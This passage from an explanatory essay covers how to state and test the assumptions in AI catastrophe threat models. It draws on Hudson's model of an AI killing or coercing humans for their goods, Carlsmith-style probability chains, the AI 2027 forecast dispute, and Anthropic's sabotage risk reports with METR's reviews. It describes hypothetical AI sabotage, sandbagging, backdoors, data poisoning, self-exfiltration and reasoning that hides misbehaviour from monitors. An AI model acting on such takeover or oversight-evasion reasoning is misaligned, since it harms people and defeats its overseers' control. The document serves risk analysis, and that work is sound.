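3. what each entity does and in what order
4. how the modeller handled eleven design concepts, such as which behaviour the modeller imposes and which arises from the individuals' decisions
5. the starting conditions
6. the input data
7. the details of each submodel

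For a threat modeller, the list of entities is probably the most valuable part, because it exposes structural assumptions. The single-AI model's list would contain one company and one system, so a reader could see at once that the model leaves out rivals and governments. Grimm and colleagues also warn that modellers tend to describe the story in their heads instead of the program. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does." For example, an author might write about power-seeking when the spreadsheet multiplies three numbers.

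The original ODD protocol did not address whether a description should explain why the modeller made each choice. The 2020 version has a place for these reasons, partly because having to give them encourages modellers to think about and test their choices. But none of its seven elements is a list of omissions or a statement of which way the result moves if an assumption fails, so a threat modeller would have to add both.

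Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is better for showing which conclusions rest on an assumption. Engineers use it to diagram safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The authoritative definition is the *GSN Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). An author draws claims, called goals, and connects them to the claims and evidence that support them. The author can also attach three kinds of background to a claim. *Context* defines a term or describes the system's operating setting, and a *justification* gives the reason for arguing in a certain way. Adelard, which makes software for such diagrams, describes an *assumption* as a supporting proposition that has no support of its own in the argument.

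In a GSN diagram of the single-AI model, the main goal would be the claim that the chance of catastrophe is 5%. The context would be one company with one system. The justification for multiplying the probabilities would be that all three steps have to happen, and the AI's fixed goal would be an assumption attached to the 5% claim. Anyone who rejects that assumption can follow the lines to see which claims depend on it.

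GSN lets an author complete the diagram without giving any evidence for an assumption, which is a weakness for this purpose. Adelard says that an explicit assumption can indicate uncertainty or a matter that another party addresses. In a threat model, an author who relies on another party should name it and check that it has done the work. The formal version of GSN from the German research institute fortiss also includes a "defeater", a challenge that a critic can direct at any element, including an assumption or a justification. A threat modeller could use one to record the observation that would lead them to drop an assumption.

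### What Google DeepMind and Bales declare

Google DeepMind published one of the most thorough declarations in AI safety as part of its safety plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, state five assumptions about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, will develop. They give evidence for each and explain how it shapes the plan:

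- Developers will continue to work within the current paradigm, which relies on more computing power and data, on learning and search, and on better algorithms.
- AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could speed up its own development.
- Capabilities will not make large jumps unless the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, do too.

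Their treatment of the current paradigm comes close to a full entry. They name two developments that would prove the assumption false and say how each would affect the plan. If progress within the paradigm slows to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous, much of their research will become irrelevant, but so will the danger, and they expect the plan to fail "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink the whole approach. They also limit most of their evidence for continued progress to the period up to 2030.

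The list doesn't rank its five assumptions by importance. Three mainly widen the range of situations the plan has to cover. If AI does stop at the human level, arrives late or never speeds up its own development, Google DeepMind will have prepared for more than it needed to. But the plan depends on the other two, that the current paradigm continues and that capabilities don't jump. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that after a single jump from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, there would very likely be some major problem they had failed to foresee. A reader in a hurry would do best to start with these two assumptions, which are first and last in the list.

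The plan also depends on an assumption that isn't in the list. In an earlier discussion of misuse, Shah and colleagues say they rely on dangerous capabilities arising in frontier models that a few central developers produce. If such capabilities instead came from combining several easily copied components, blocking access to one would not work, because an attacker could rebuild it without the safeguards.

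They handle some omissions well. They leave out goal drift, in which a system's goals change as it reasons or learns while in use, so their plan assumes something like the fixed goal of the single-AI model. They explain why they think this risk is distant and recommend monitoring how well AI systems learn new skills from little experience, since improvement in that ability would make goal drift more plausible. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a benchmark designed to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation has since reported, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a score of 97.5% on the original version. That doesn't show that goals drift, but the plan gives no score at which to stop deferring the risk, so readers can't tell whether that point has been reached.

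Bales instead makes his threat model conditional. He says that an author can either assess how plausible a claim about the future is or assume it, and he chooses to assume. His three numbered assumptions are that no single actor will decisively dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with it, and that no AI agent will have unbounded, insatiable goals. He also assumes that AI will rapidly become more sophisticated and more widely used. He doesn't argue for any of this, beyond saying that the scenario is plausible enough to prepare for.

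The numbered assumptions are easy to test against events because Bales says what each one excludes. Slow change, for example, excludes radical transformations over weeks, days or hours. He explains that the assumptions limit only where the inquiry starts, though they look like domain assumptions. When he gets to the catastrophe itself, he says he will feel free to violate them, and he discusses extreme concentration of power. That is a reasonable way to build a threat model, since a world with many powers could turn into a world with one. But he should have said so where he introduced the assumptions, because a reader who takes "in the coming decades" literally will think he is contradicting himself.

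### Putting the conditions into the headline

Many readers of a threat model see only its main claim, so that claim has to include the critical assumptions and the domain of validity. The single-AI model's headline should be "If one company's system is so far ahead that no rival can interfere, and nobody changes its goal before it can act, our illustrative probabilities give a 5% chance of catastrophe", rather than "AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe". The bioweapons model needs only a short qualifier, as in "Counting only attacks by terrorists, open release increases the danger." Negligibility assumptions can stay in the full declaration if they are correct.

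Stating the conditions in a headline claim can make it more interesting, though authors may worry that they weaken it. Bales doesn't repeat his assumptions in his abstract or conclusion. He could have written that AI might plausibly cause an existential catastrophe even if the world starts out with many powers, a manageable pace of change and no insatiable AI agents. Sceptics of AI takeover would then have seen immediately why the paper concerns them too.

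Conditions often disappear from summaries because the full declaration is long. Grimm and colleagues report that ODD descriptions typically take up 5 to 10 pages, often end up in supplements to journal articles, and may get less careful reading there. Their template, *Summary ODD* (Grimm, 2020), recommends writing the full description first, ideally having other people evaluate it, and only then summarising it. A threat modeller should also check that the summary keeps every critical assumption. Google DeepMind's plan would narrowly fail this check, because the numbered list of four background assumptions in its extended abstract leaves out the continuation of the current paradigm, even though a new paradigm would mean starting the plan again. The abstract does mention a focus on foundation models that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, but it doesn't explain what happens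 to the plan if that focus turns out to be wrong.

*Modelling HIV/AIDS epidemiological complexity* reviewed 154 articles on agent-based models and found that 34 did not explicitly mention any limitations and only 6 used ODD. The reviewers searched only the articles themselves, so they missed at least one that mentioned ODD in its supplement.

A boilerplate caveat is hardly better than none. "All models are simplifications, and readers should interpret these results with caution" is true of every model, so it gives the reader nothing to check. An author can test a sentence for boilerplate by pasting it into the declaration of an unrelated model. If it is still true there, it should go. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the extreme difficulty of predicting the future. That acknowledgment would fail the test on its own, but they immediately say which predictions could fail and what they would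 do about it.

Redactions are the hardest case because the author may have a good reason for them. Suppose a company estimates that its AI system adds little to the danger from bioweapons, and that this estimate depends on one laboratory step remaining difficult for amateurs. Publishing the step could help an attacker. But if the company blacks out the paragraph, readers cannot tell whether it is hiding a minor detail or an assumption the whole result depends on. The company can keep the step secret and still disclose that the estimate rests on an unpublished assumption about laboratory skill, and that the danger would be greater if the assumption failed. It can also name the outside experts who have seen the evidence. It should arrange for those experts to announce if the assumption no longer holds, since nobody else will be able to notice.

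## Testing which assumptions the result depends on

To list assumptions in order of importance, an author has to know which ones the result depends on. The author can find out by replacing one assumption with a more realistic one, leaving the others alone and working out the result again. Modellers call this sensitivity analysis. It is easiest to follow in a model small enough to solve by hand, such as Hudson's answer to Cowen's challenge.

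### An economy in which one trader can kill the others

In the textbook model that Hudson adapts, each consumer owns some of every good, and nobody produces anything. Consumers sell some of what they own and buy other goods to get the highest utility they can afford, where utility measures how well their wants are met. At equilibrium prices, consumers want exactly as much of every good as there is.

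Hudson makes one consumer a superintelligent AI and gives it the option to kill all the others and take their goods before trading starts. He proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone else, and that no other equilibrium gives it higher utility.

In the proof, an AI that kills everyone consumes everything in the economy, so it couldn't get more of any good by trading instead. Because Hudson assumes that the AI always prefers more of a good to less, trading can't leave it better off.

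Hudson's stated assumptions rule out the tie he allows for, in which the AI gets everything it wants anyway and is indifferent to whether people live. The other consumers start with some of every good, and every good has a positive price because everyone wants more of it, so they can always afford to consume something the AI would rather have for itself. A tie would require assuming instead that the AI's wants can be fully satisfied.

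Hudson admits that adding an option to kill everybody feels "almost like cheating". His defense is that many people deny that killing everyone and taking their goods would serve most goals. The model makes it harder for them to disagree without saying which assumption they reject.

### Changing the assumptions

Hudson gives no numerical example, so the following numbers are invented. In an economy with two goods, the AI owns 2 units of X and 8 of Y, while the humans, treated as a single trader, own 8 of X and 2 of Y. Each side's utility is √(xy), where x and y are the quantities it consumes. Without trade, the AI's utility is √(2 × 8) = 4. Since there are 10 units of each good and both sides value the goods equally, the two prices are equal. The AI trades 3 units of Y for 3 of X and ends up with 5 of each, for a utility of 5. If it kills the humans, it has 10 of each and a utility of 10.

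Hudson assumes that the AI's attempt to kill is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *p* and the AI ends up with nothing if it fails. Killing then gives the AI 10*p* on average, which is more than the 5 from trade only if *p* is above 0.5. If a failed attempt ends trade but leaves the AI with its own goods, killing gives it 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than trade if *p* is above about 0.17. So an author who makes success uncertain must also specify what happens to the AI if the attempt fails.

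The formula for utility also starts to matter. In Hudson's model, utility only has to rank the AI's options, and *xy* ranks them in the same order as √(xy). But when the AI has to weigh a gamble, it matters how much better one option is than another. With *xy*, trade has a utility of 25 and successful killing 100, so the AI prefers to attempt killing when its chance of success is above 0.25, even if failure leaves it with nothing. With √(xy), the threshold is 0.5. Relaxing one assumption has therefore made the result depend on a choice that could not have affected the original theorem.

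A reader of Hudson's post suggested adding production, because people may have an advantage over the AI in making some things. Suppose the human goods exist only if living people make them. Killing everyone then leaves the AI with only its own 2 units of X and 8 of Y, for a utility of 4, which is less than it gets from trade. The theorem fails because its proof assumed the same quantity of goods whether or not anyone was alive.

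This protects people less than it seems to. If the AI can replace a share *r* of what the humans made, killing them gives it 2 + 8*r* units of X and 8 + 2*r* of Y. Killing is again the better option for the AI once *r* is above about 0.13. The threshold is low because the AI is short of X, which makes up most of what the humans supply. Replacing an eighth of their output raises its stock of X by half, from 2 units to 3.

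Testing assumptions only one at a time can miss combinations that change the result. If the AI has a 60% chance of success and Hudson's other assumptions are unchanged, killing is worth 6, still more than trade. If success is certain but the AI can replace only half of human production, killing is worth about 7.3, also more than trade. With both changes, killing is worth about 0.6 × 7.3 = 4.4, which is less than trade.

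Hudson's model also treats killing people and taking their property as a single action, although the AI gains only from the taking. Suppose the AI could instead force people to keep working and hand over everything except the fifth of their output that they need to live on. It would then have 8.4 units of X and 9.6 of Y, for a utility of about 9. This is better for the AI than trade, and better than killing them unless it can replace more than 80% of what they make. The conclusion that people die is therefore much more fragile than the conclusion that they lose control of what they own.

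Another objection is that the AI would trade if its makers gave it an aversion to killing that outweighed the 5 units of utility it stands to gain. Hudson expects this and replies that nobody has specified a goal that is both safe and useful, and that nobody would know how to give an AI such a goal even if they had specified one.

None of these tests can show whether an AI could find a way to kill everyone, and Hudson says the same of the model. The model includes killing as a ready-made action, so it doesn't meet Kovarik and colleagues' condition that a model should build harm out of simpler parts.

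### A declaration for Hudson's model

Someone could now write a declaration whose question is whether an AI would gain more by killing people than by trading with them. Its domain of validity is a future in which one AI is strong enough to kill everybody and no longer needs much of what they make. Its headline could be "An AI that wants only goods, can kill everyone without risk, and can replace enough of what they make gains more by killing them than by trading with them." All the assumptions in the table bear on that one conclusion, and the thresholds come from the invented numbers.

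| Assumption | Kind and reason | Evidence | If it fails | What would retire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The humans' goods remain available after the humans die. | Heuristic: the simplest textbook model has no production, but a later version could add it. | True of land and ore. False of anything that people have to keep making. | Trade wins unless the AI can replace about 13% of what people supply. | AI companies find that some essential part of their hardware needs human workers whom no machine can replace. |
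| An attempt to kill everyone always succeeds. | Domain: the model is about what an AI would want to do if it could. | None in the model. Hudson expects an AI's many copies to give it a technological edge. | Trade wins below a 50% chance of success, or 17% if failure costs the AI only its trade. | Realistic exercises show that defenders usually stop such an attempt. |
| The AI cares only about its own goods and always wants more. | Focus: the model isolates one incentive. | Nobody knows what future systems will want. | Trade wins if an aversion to killing outweighs the gain. | Developers can verify that a system has such an aversion. |
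| The AI must either kill everyone or trade. | Tractability: two options keep the proof short. | None. People have often taken goods by force without killing the owners. | People may survive but lose control of their goods. | An AI system takes resources by threats or fraud. |
| The AI always picks the option with the highest utility. | Idealisation, taken over from the textbook model. | Hudson thinks it describes current language models badly but expects it to fit powerful future ones. | Unknown. | Very capable systems turn out not to pursue goals consistently. |

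The model's most important omission is other AIs. Hudson says economists often expect other AIs to keep a dangerous one in check, whereas he expects AIs that all want people dead to coordinate and split the spoils. The model can't show which expectation is right, so the declaration should list the direction of the omission's effect as unknown.

### Carlsmith's six steps, forwards and backwards

A probability model can be as sensitive to its structure as Hudson's economy. Carlsmith's 5% estimate, for example, is the product of the probabilities of six claims, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The first claim is that people will be able to build powerful AI systems. The other five concern the incentives to build them, the difficulty of making them safe, damage of more than a trillion dollars, the disempowerment of humanity, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

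In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post announcing the report, Carlsmith calls his views "rough, unstable". A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument. Small revisions can produce a change that large, since raising each of six probabilities by about 12% of its value doubles their product.

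Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects to the argument's structure because someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. If the argument instead lists six things that could each save humanity, the same habit gives a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

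Suppose that six conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are. If a catastrophe happens exactly when all six are met, its probability is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If it is averted exactly when all six are met, its probability is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. The six estimates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the structure of the model. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference page, describes Carlsmith's model as an intersection of conditions and a later essay by Soares as a union, in which any one of several conditions can cause the catastrophe.

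Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but they are hard to estimate because people may not adjust enough for what the earlier steps imply. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in a careful one, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three 50% chances gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The correct calculation multiplies 50%, 82% and 89%, which gives 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

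Soares also tested his own estimates on a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument. He gave the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a 77% chance of catastrophe. He then chose numbers off the cuff for the six-step version and got 69%. He had changed only how he divided the question. The gap of eight percentage points is much smaller than the one between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%, so the number of steps explains little of their disagreement. Soares says the two must also disagree about AI, for instance about how hard it will be to make safe.

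In his point-by-point reply to Soares's comments, Carlsmith says that some arguments do need many things to go right or wrong. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. An author should find out how many separate conditions an argument contains instead of always preferring fewer. If a hidden factor affects several steps, a good formulation makes it a separate step. In the two-worlds example, the author would first ask how likely a careless world is.

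Soares's best suggestion is to set a list of conditions for catastrophe beside one for survival. He supposes, for example, that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is pretty easy, and researchers are competent and careful about alignment. Someone might give these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. If the same person accepted Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe, the two would add up to only 27.5%, so at least one of the lists must leave out many ways its outcome could happen.

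Carlsmith identifies some of them in his reply to the example. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If people have a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the total probability of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.20, or 38%. That leaves 57 percentage points of the person's 95% unexplained, so they still have to find more ways to survive or accept that the 5% was too low.

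### Letting the events race each other

In 2023, Froolow, who has taught modelling in health economics, tested a different structural assumption in an entry for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Froolow had searched the forums where people discuss AI risk and found many ways of estimating the numbers but only one published model structure, Carlsmith's. Modellers in health economics also tend to focus on their numbers and overlook the structure.

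Carlsmith's model doesn't account for when events happen. Froolow compares it to a hurdles race with one runner, who destroys humanity on reaching the finish. The model gives the probability that the runner clears every hurdle. But if there are other runners, it also matters who finishes first. These runners represent events that would rule out an AI catastrophe, such as researchers making AI completely safe or a nuclear war killing everyone.

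Froolow kept Carlsmith's steps but gave each one a duration and added the competing events. The probabilities and dates came from Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The simulation drew dates at random from the answers and checked which event came first, repeating this thousands of times. Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its survey average so that any difference would come from the model's structure. The chance of a catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

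The survey's median dates hide this effect. They put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and the solution to alignment in 2060, just too late. Yet about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first. An invented example shows why the spread matters. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2040, 2055 or 2070, and the solution in 2045, 2060 or 2075. In a model that uses only the middle dates, 2055 and 2060, the solution always comes too late. But it comes first in three of the nine possible combinations.

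Froolow admits several weaknesses. The survey had ambiguous questions and didn't ask respondents to assume a catastrophe by 2070, although the contest concerned AI developed by then. The model treats a solution to alignment as a single event that removes the danger completely. It counts respondents who gave no date for a solution as believing that one is impossible. Carlsmith's model avoids such assumptions by being more abstract, and Froolow doesn't claim to have built a better one for every purpose.

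The drop is also not all good news. Some of the probability moves from AI to outcomes such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule, because the new model adds unrelated catastrophes as well as a race to solve alignment. Adding these one at a time would have shown how much of the drop came from researchers solving alignment.

Whether the clock is a critical assumption depends on the question. Froolow thinks Carlsmith mainly wanted to know whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk at all, and both 9.8% and 6.7% suggest that it is. The contest asked for a probability, so the difference of about a third between those estimates was a large error. The clock matters even more to someone deciding whether to delay AI, because a model without one can't represent the benefit of waiting. In Froolow's simulation, the risk was about half as high if AI arrived in 2070 as in 2024, because researchers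 had longer to make it safe.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The most detailed public test of an AI forecast's assumptions so far concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one version, kills everyone. The group supported the scenario with a computer model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, which it defined as an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code and published the results that June. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objects more to the shape of the curves than to the forecasters' numbers.

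One part of the model relies on the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started from 15 minutes and gave a probability of about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on. An endless series of such doublings takes

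4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula for that date, so, as titotal observes, the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if an AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond.

The starting point has surprisingly little effect on when the AI reaches a finite target. On the curve alone, an AI takes ten doublings, or about 29 months, to get from 15 minutes to 256 hours. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, it needs 46 doublings to reach roughly the same horizon, but they take under 45 months. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the AI by little more than a year. When a Reddit user tried this change in the full simulation, which also included slower curves, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

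A result that barely changes when its inputs change can be a warning sign. Authors usually like to report this kind of stability, but a forecast of AI progress ought to change a lot if today's AI is billions of times less capable than the author thought.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The curve reaches infinity in 90 months if each doubling takes 5% less time, and in 30 months if each takes 15% less. The original model used a range of values for many of its parameters but exactly 10% for this one in every run of this curve. A graph the group shared publicly used 15%, and one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, later agreed that the graph did not closely represent the model's typical runs.

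Titotal also ran the model backwards to 2022. The group had assumed that AI tools speed up AI research, which brings better tools sooner. Its formula implied that research was now about 66% faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made progress only 3% to 30% faster. Titotal needed only the model and its documentation to find this mismatch.

Even a close fit to the data would not have shown which curve to use. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data, which had only 11 points, and found a negligible difference in fit. One curve reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months in that year. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story for ignoring some of the data or expecting the trend to change. Their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder range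 from less than a year away to never.

Checking one suspicious assumption is not enough to find such problems. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier attempt that set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in the code, because it looked wrong, but missed several of the issues that titotal found. In the original model, even the curve labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially, because the speed-up from AI tools applied to every curve.

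### What the forecasters changed

Lifland replied for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the public graph was misleading and withdrew one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They admitted that their choice of this particular curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also defended including factors for which they had no data, arguing that leaving them out would be a worse guess. They said titotal's objections weren't strong enough to overturn their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

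That claim is quite modest. Lifland calculated that without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower but still above 10%. So the curve is a critical assumption for the forecast's median date, but perhaps not for the claim that people should prepare for an early arrival. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. That complaint is reasonable for curves that nobody meant as precise fits, but it doesn't answer the nanosecond test, which uses no past data.

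Lifland had released a revised model shortly before the critique appeared. It replaced the single 10% figure with a range and moved the median dates to 2029 and 2030. The reply at first said that titotal's objections would not move the group's overall median significantly, but it was later edited to say that a significant move was plausible.

The larger change came in December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median date for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later. The group attributes this mainly to a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, and says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

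The new model keeps superexponential growth as the default, but users can switch to exponential or slower growth on its website. The announcement says only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland sets his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Adding time for unknown mistakes is crude, but it is better than ignoring the remaining uncertainty.

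Readers may not learn what caused a revision even when it is announced. In January 2026, the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* because several news articles about the new forecasts contained substantial errors. The group has updated its forecasts again since then.

### A procedure for testing a threat model

An author can do most of this without special software, in four steps:

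1. **Vary the values.** Choose a range for each number before looking at what it does to the result, and write down the evidence for the range. Find the value at which the conclusion changes, and ask whether the true value could plausibly be on the other side. Then vary the numbers together, since two harmless changes can combine to reverse the result. Finally, set an important input to an absurd value. If the conclusion hardly changes, find out why.
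2. **Vary the structure.** Keep the numbers the same where possible, so that any difference comes from the structure. Add an actor or an option, let events happen in a different order, or ask what would have to go right instead of what would have to go wrong. If the model describes change over time, run it backwards and compare it with what has already happened. Make one structural change at a time before trying combinations.
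3. **Have a critic propose the alternative.** Authors tend to test the alternatives they have already thought of. Give the model and its code to someone who doubts the conclusion, and ask for a specific replacement for the assumption they find least convincing. A small bounty may help. The author should run the critic's version and publish the result even if the replacement seems implausible, together with the reasons for doubting it.
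4. **Report what flips.** For each change, state the old result, the new one and whether the conclusion survived. Include changes that made no difference, so that other people needn't repeat them, and list the assumptions that nobody tested. When a later version gives a different answer, say how much of the difference comes from new evidence and how much from rebuilding the model.

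## What developers' risk reports declare and what reviewers found missing

Some companies that build advanced AI now publish threat models of their own systems, and outside reviewers have checked a few of them. The reviews show which assumptions an author can miss even when a lot depends on the conclusion.

### What developers have to write and what they promise

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, roughly those large enough to affect society. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories should develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and build risk models on those scenarios, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. They report the results to the EU's AI Office, along with their reasons for considering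 the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

Those conditions come close to a domain of validity. The chapter also calls for signatories to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, but this leaves out many other assumptions in a risk model. For example, a developer could probably comply without mentioning that its estimate relies on its test environments having no internet connection.

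*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' public safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their AI. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

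The score for risk identification covers risk modelling, classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. The median score was 16%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would earn only 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company can model every harm in those categories carefully without having anyone look for harms outside them.

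All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. This makes it hard to identify critical assumptions, because readers can't tell whether a changed assumption should change the decision unless they know which results would be unacceptable.

The scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, so they don't show how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company may well model risks better than it commits to in its framework, and reading its risk models would show whether it does.

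### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in it that they knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. The report covers *sabotage risk*, the risk that an AI system acting on its own and against its makers' intentions contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It focuses on one model, Claude Opus 4, and leaves out other harms, such as helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic (2025) dates the assessment to early summer 2025, with evidence mostly from before 20 August.

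The report considers nine pathways, each of which could prepare the ground for a catastrophe. An AI system could:

1. hold back effort across safety research in general
2. sabotage particular safety projects
3. hide backdoors in code to help a future misaligned model
4. poison the training data of future models
5. leak information to harm its developer
6. copy itself out of the company and operate independently
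7. keep running inside the company without permission
8. sabotage research at other large AI developers
9. sabotage decisions in major governments.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. They based this on three general claims: the model is unreliable at very complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning when it attempts one, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

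The research organisation METR had access to unredacted drafts and agreed that the risk was low. But its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says Anthropic should have made clearer which evidence was critical to that conclusion. For example, Anthropic supported its claim about unreliability with test results, informal observations and the model's similarity to earlier ones, without saying which of these mattered most.

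METR also found the claim about hidden reasoning too vague, because Anthropic hadn't specified how complex a task had to be. It suggested specifying the length of task over which a model could not hide what it was doing. METR thought an AI system might follow misaligned goals almost by instinct, without reasoning about them in words. The claim might then be true of an elaborate plot without ruling out simple misbehaviour.

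Anthropic also hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of two of the nine pathways, sabotaging a safety project and poisoning training data. METR noted that the difficulty probably depends on the precautions Anthropic takes, and that current systems might be capable of such sabotage without them. The estimate for these pathways therefore depended on assumptions about Anthropic's precautions as well as the model's capabilities.

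### An assumption that failed when someone asked about it

METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. One was that there was no known reason why the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, would look misleadingly innocent. In particular, METR asked whether Anthropic had penalised the model during training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour.

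Such penalties matter because a model might learn to stop writing about misbehaviour without learning to stop misbehaving. Anyone who found nothing suspicious in its reasoning would then have less reason to feel reassured.

Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR still thought that Opus 4 was too limited to pose a significant sabotage risk, so the mistake didn't overturn the conclusion. But it weakened two of the three general claims, and METR ended up only "mostly" agreeing with those two.

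The checklist worked because each item was specific enough that it could turn out to be false. METR also tried to check the written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know the questions but have to rely on METR for most of the results.

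An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Bowman and colleagues say that the process led them to revise their threat models substantially and contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, and explicitly excluded threat models in which people do harm on purpose. The list of pathways shrank to eight because it no longer included leaks that harm the developer. An author who removes a pathway should explain why, because a shorter list can lower the risk estimate even if the risk hasn't changed.

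Anthropic again concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed, but it was less satisfied with the four claims behind that conclusion. In the table, "dangerous goals" means goals that are misaligned, dangerous and coherent enough to guide a model's behaviour.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | One of METR's doubts |
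|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. | Agrees | Opus 4.6 may differ too much from the previous model for that model's good behaviour to be strong evidence. |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment, its set of tests for misaligned behaviour, found no evidence of such goals. | Agrees | Anthropic never says how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of them. |
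| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. | Uncertain | The model may recognise that the test scenarios are artificial. |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place. | Agrees | The main evidence about the limits of its ability to work alone is a small survey of employees. |

The second doubt is about what observation would show that an assumption should be dropped. If Anthropic had said in advance what dangerous goals would look like in its tests, a reader could judge whether finding no evidence of them was informative.

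This time Anthropic did list the "load-bearing" claims that determine whether its assessment would also apply to other models in the near future. These claims state the assessment's domain of validity as conditions that people can check. The list concentrated on Anthropic's own models and precautions, and METR thought it should also have included the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. If one did, Anthropic's argument against the risk of sabotage at other developers would be much weaker.

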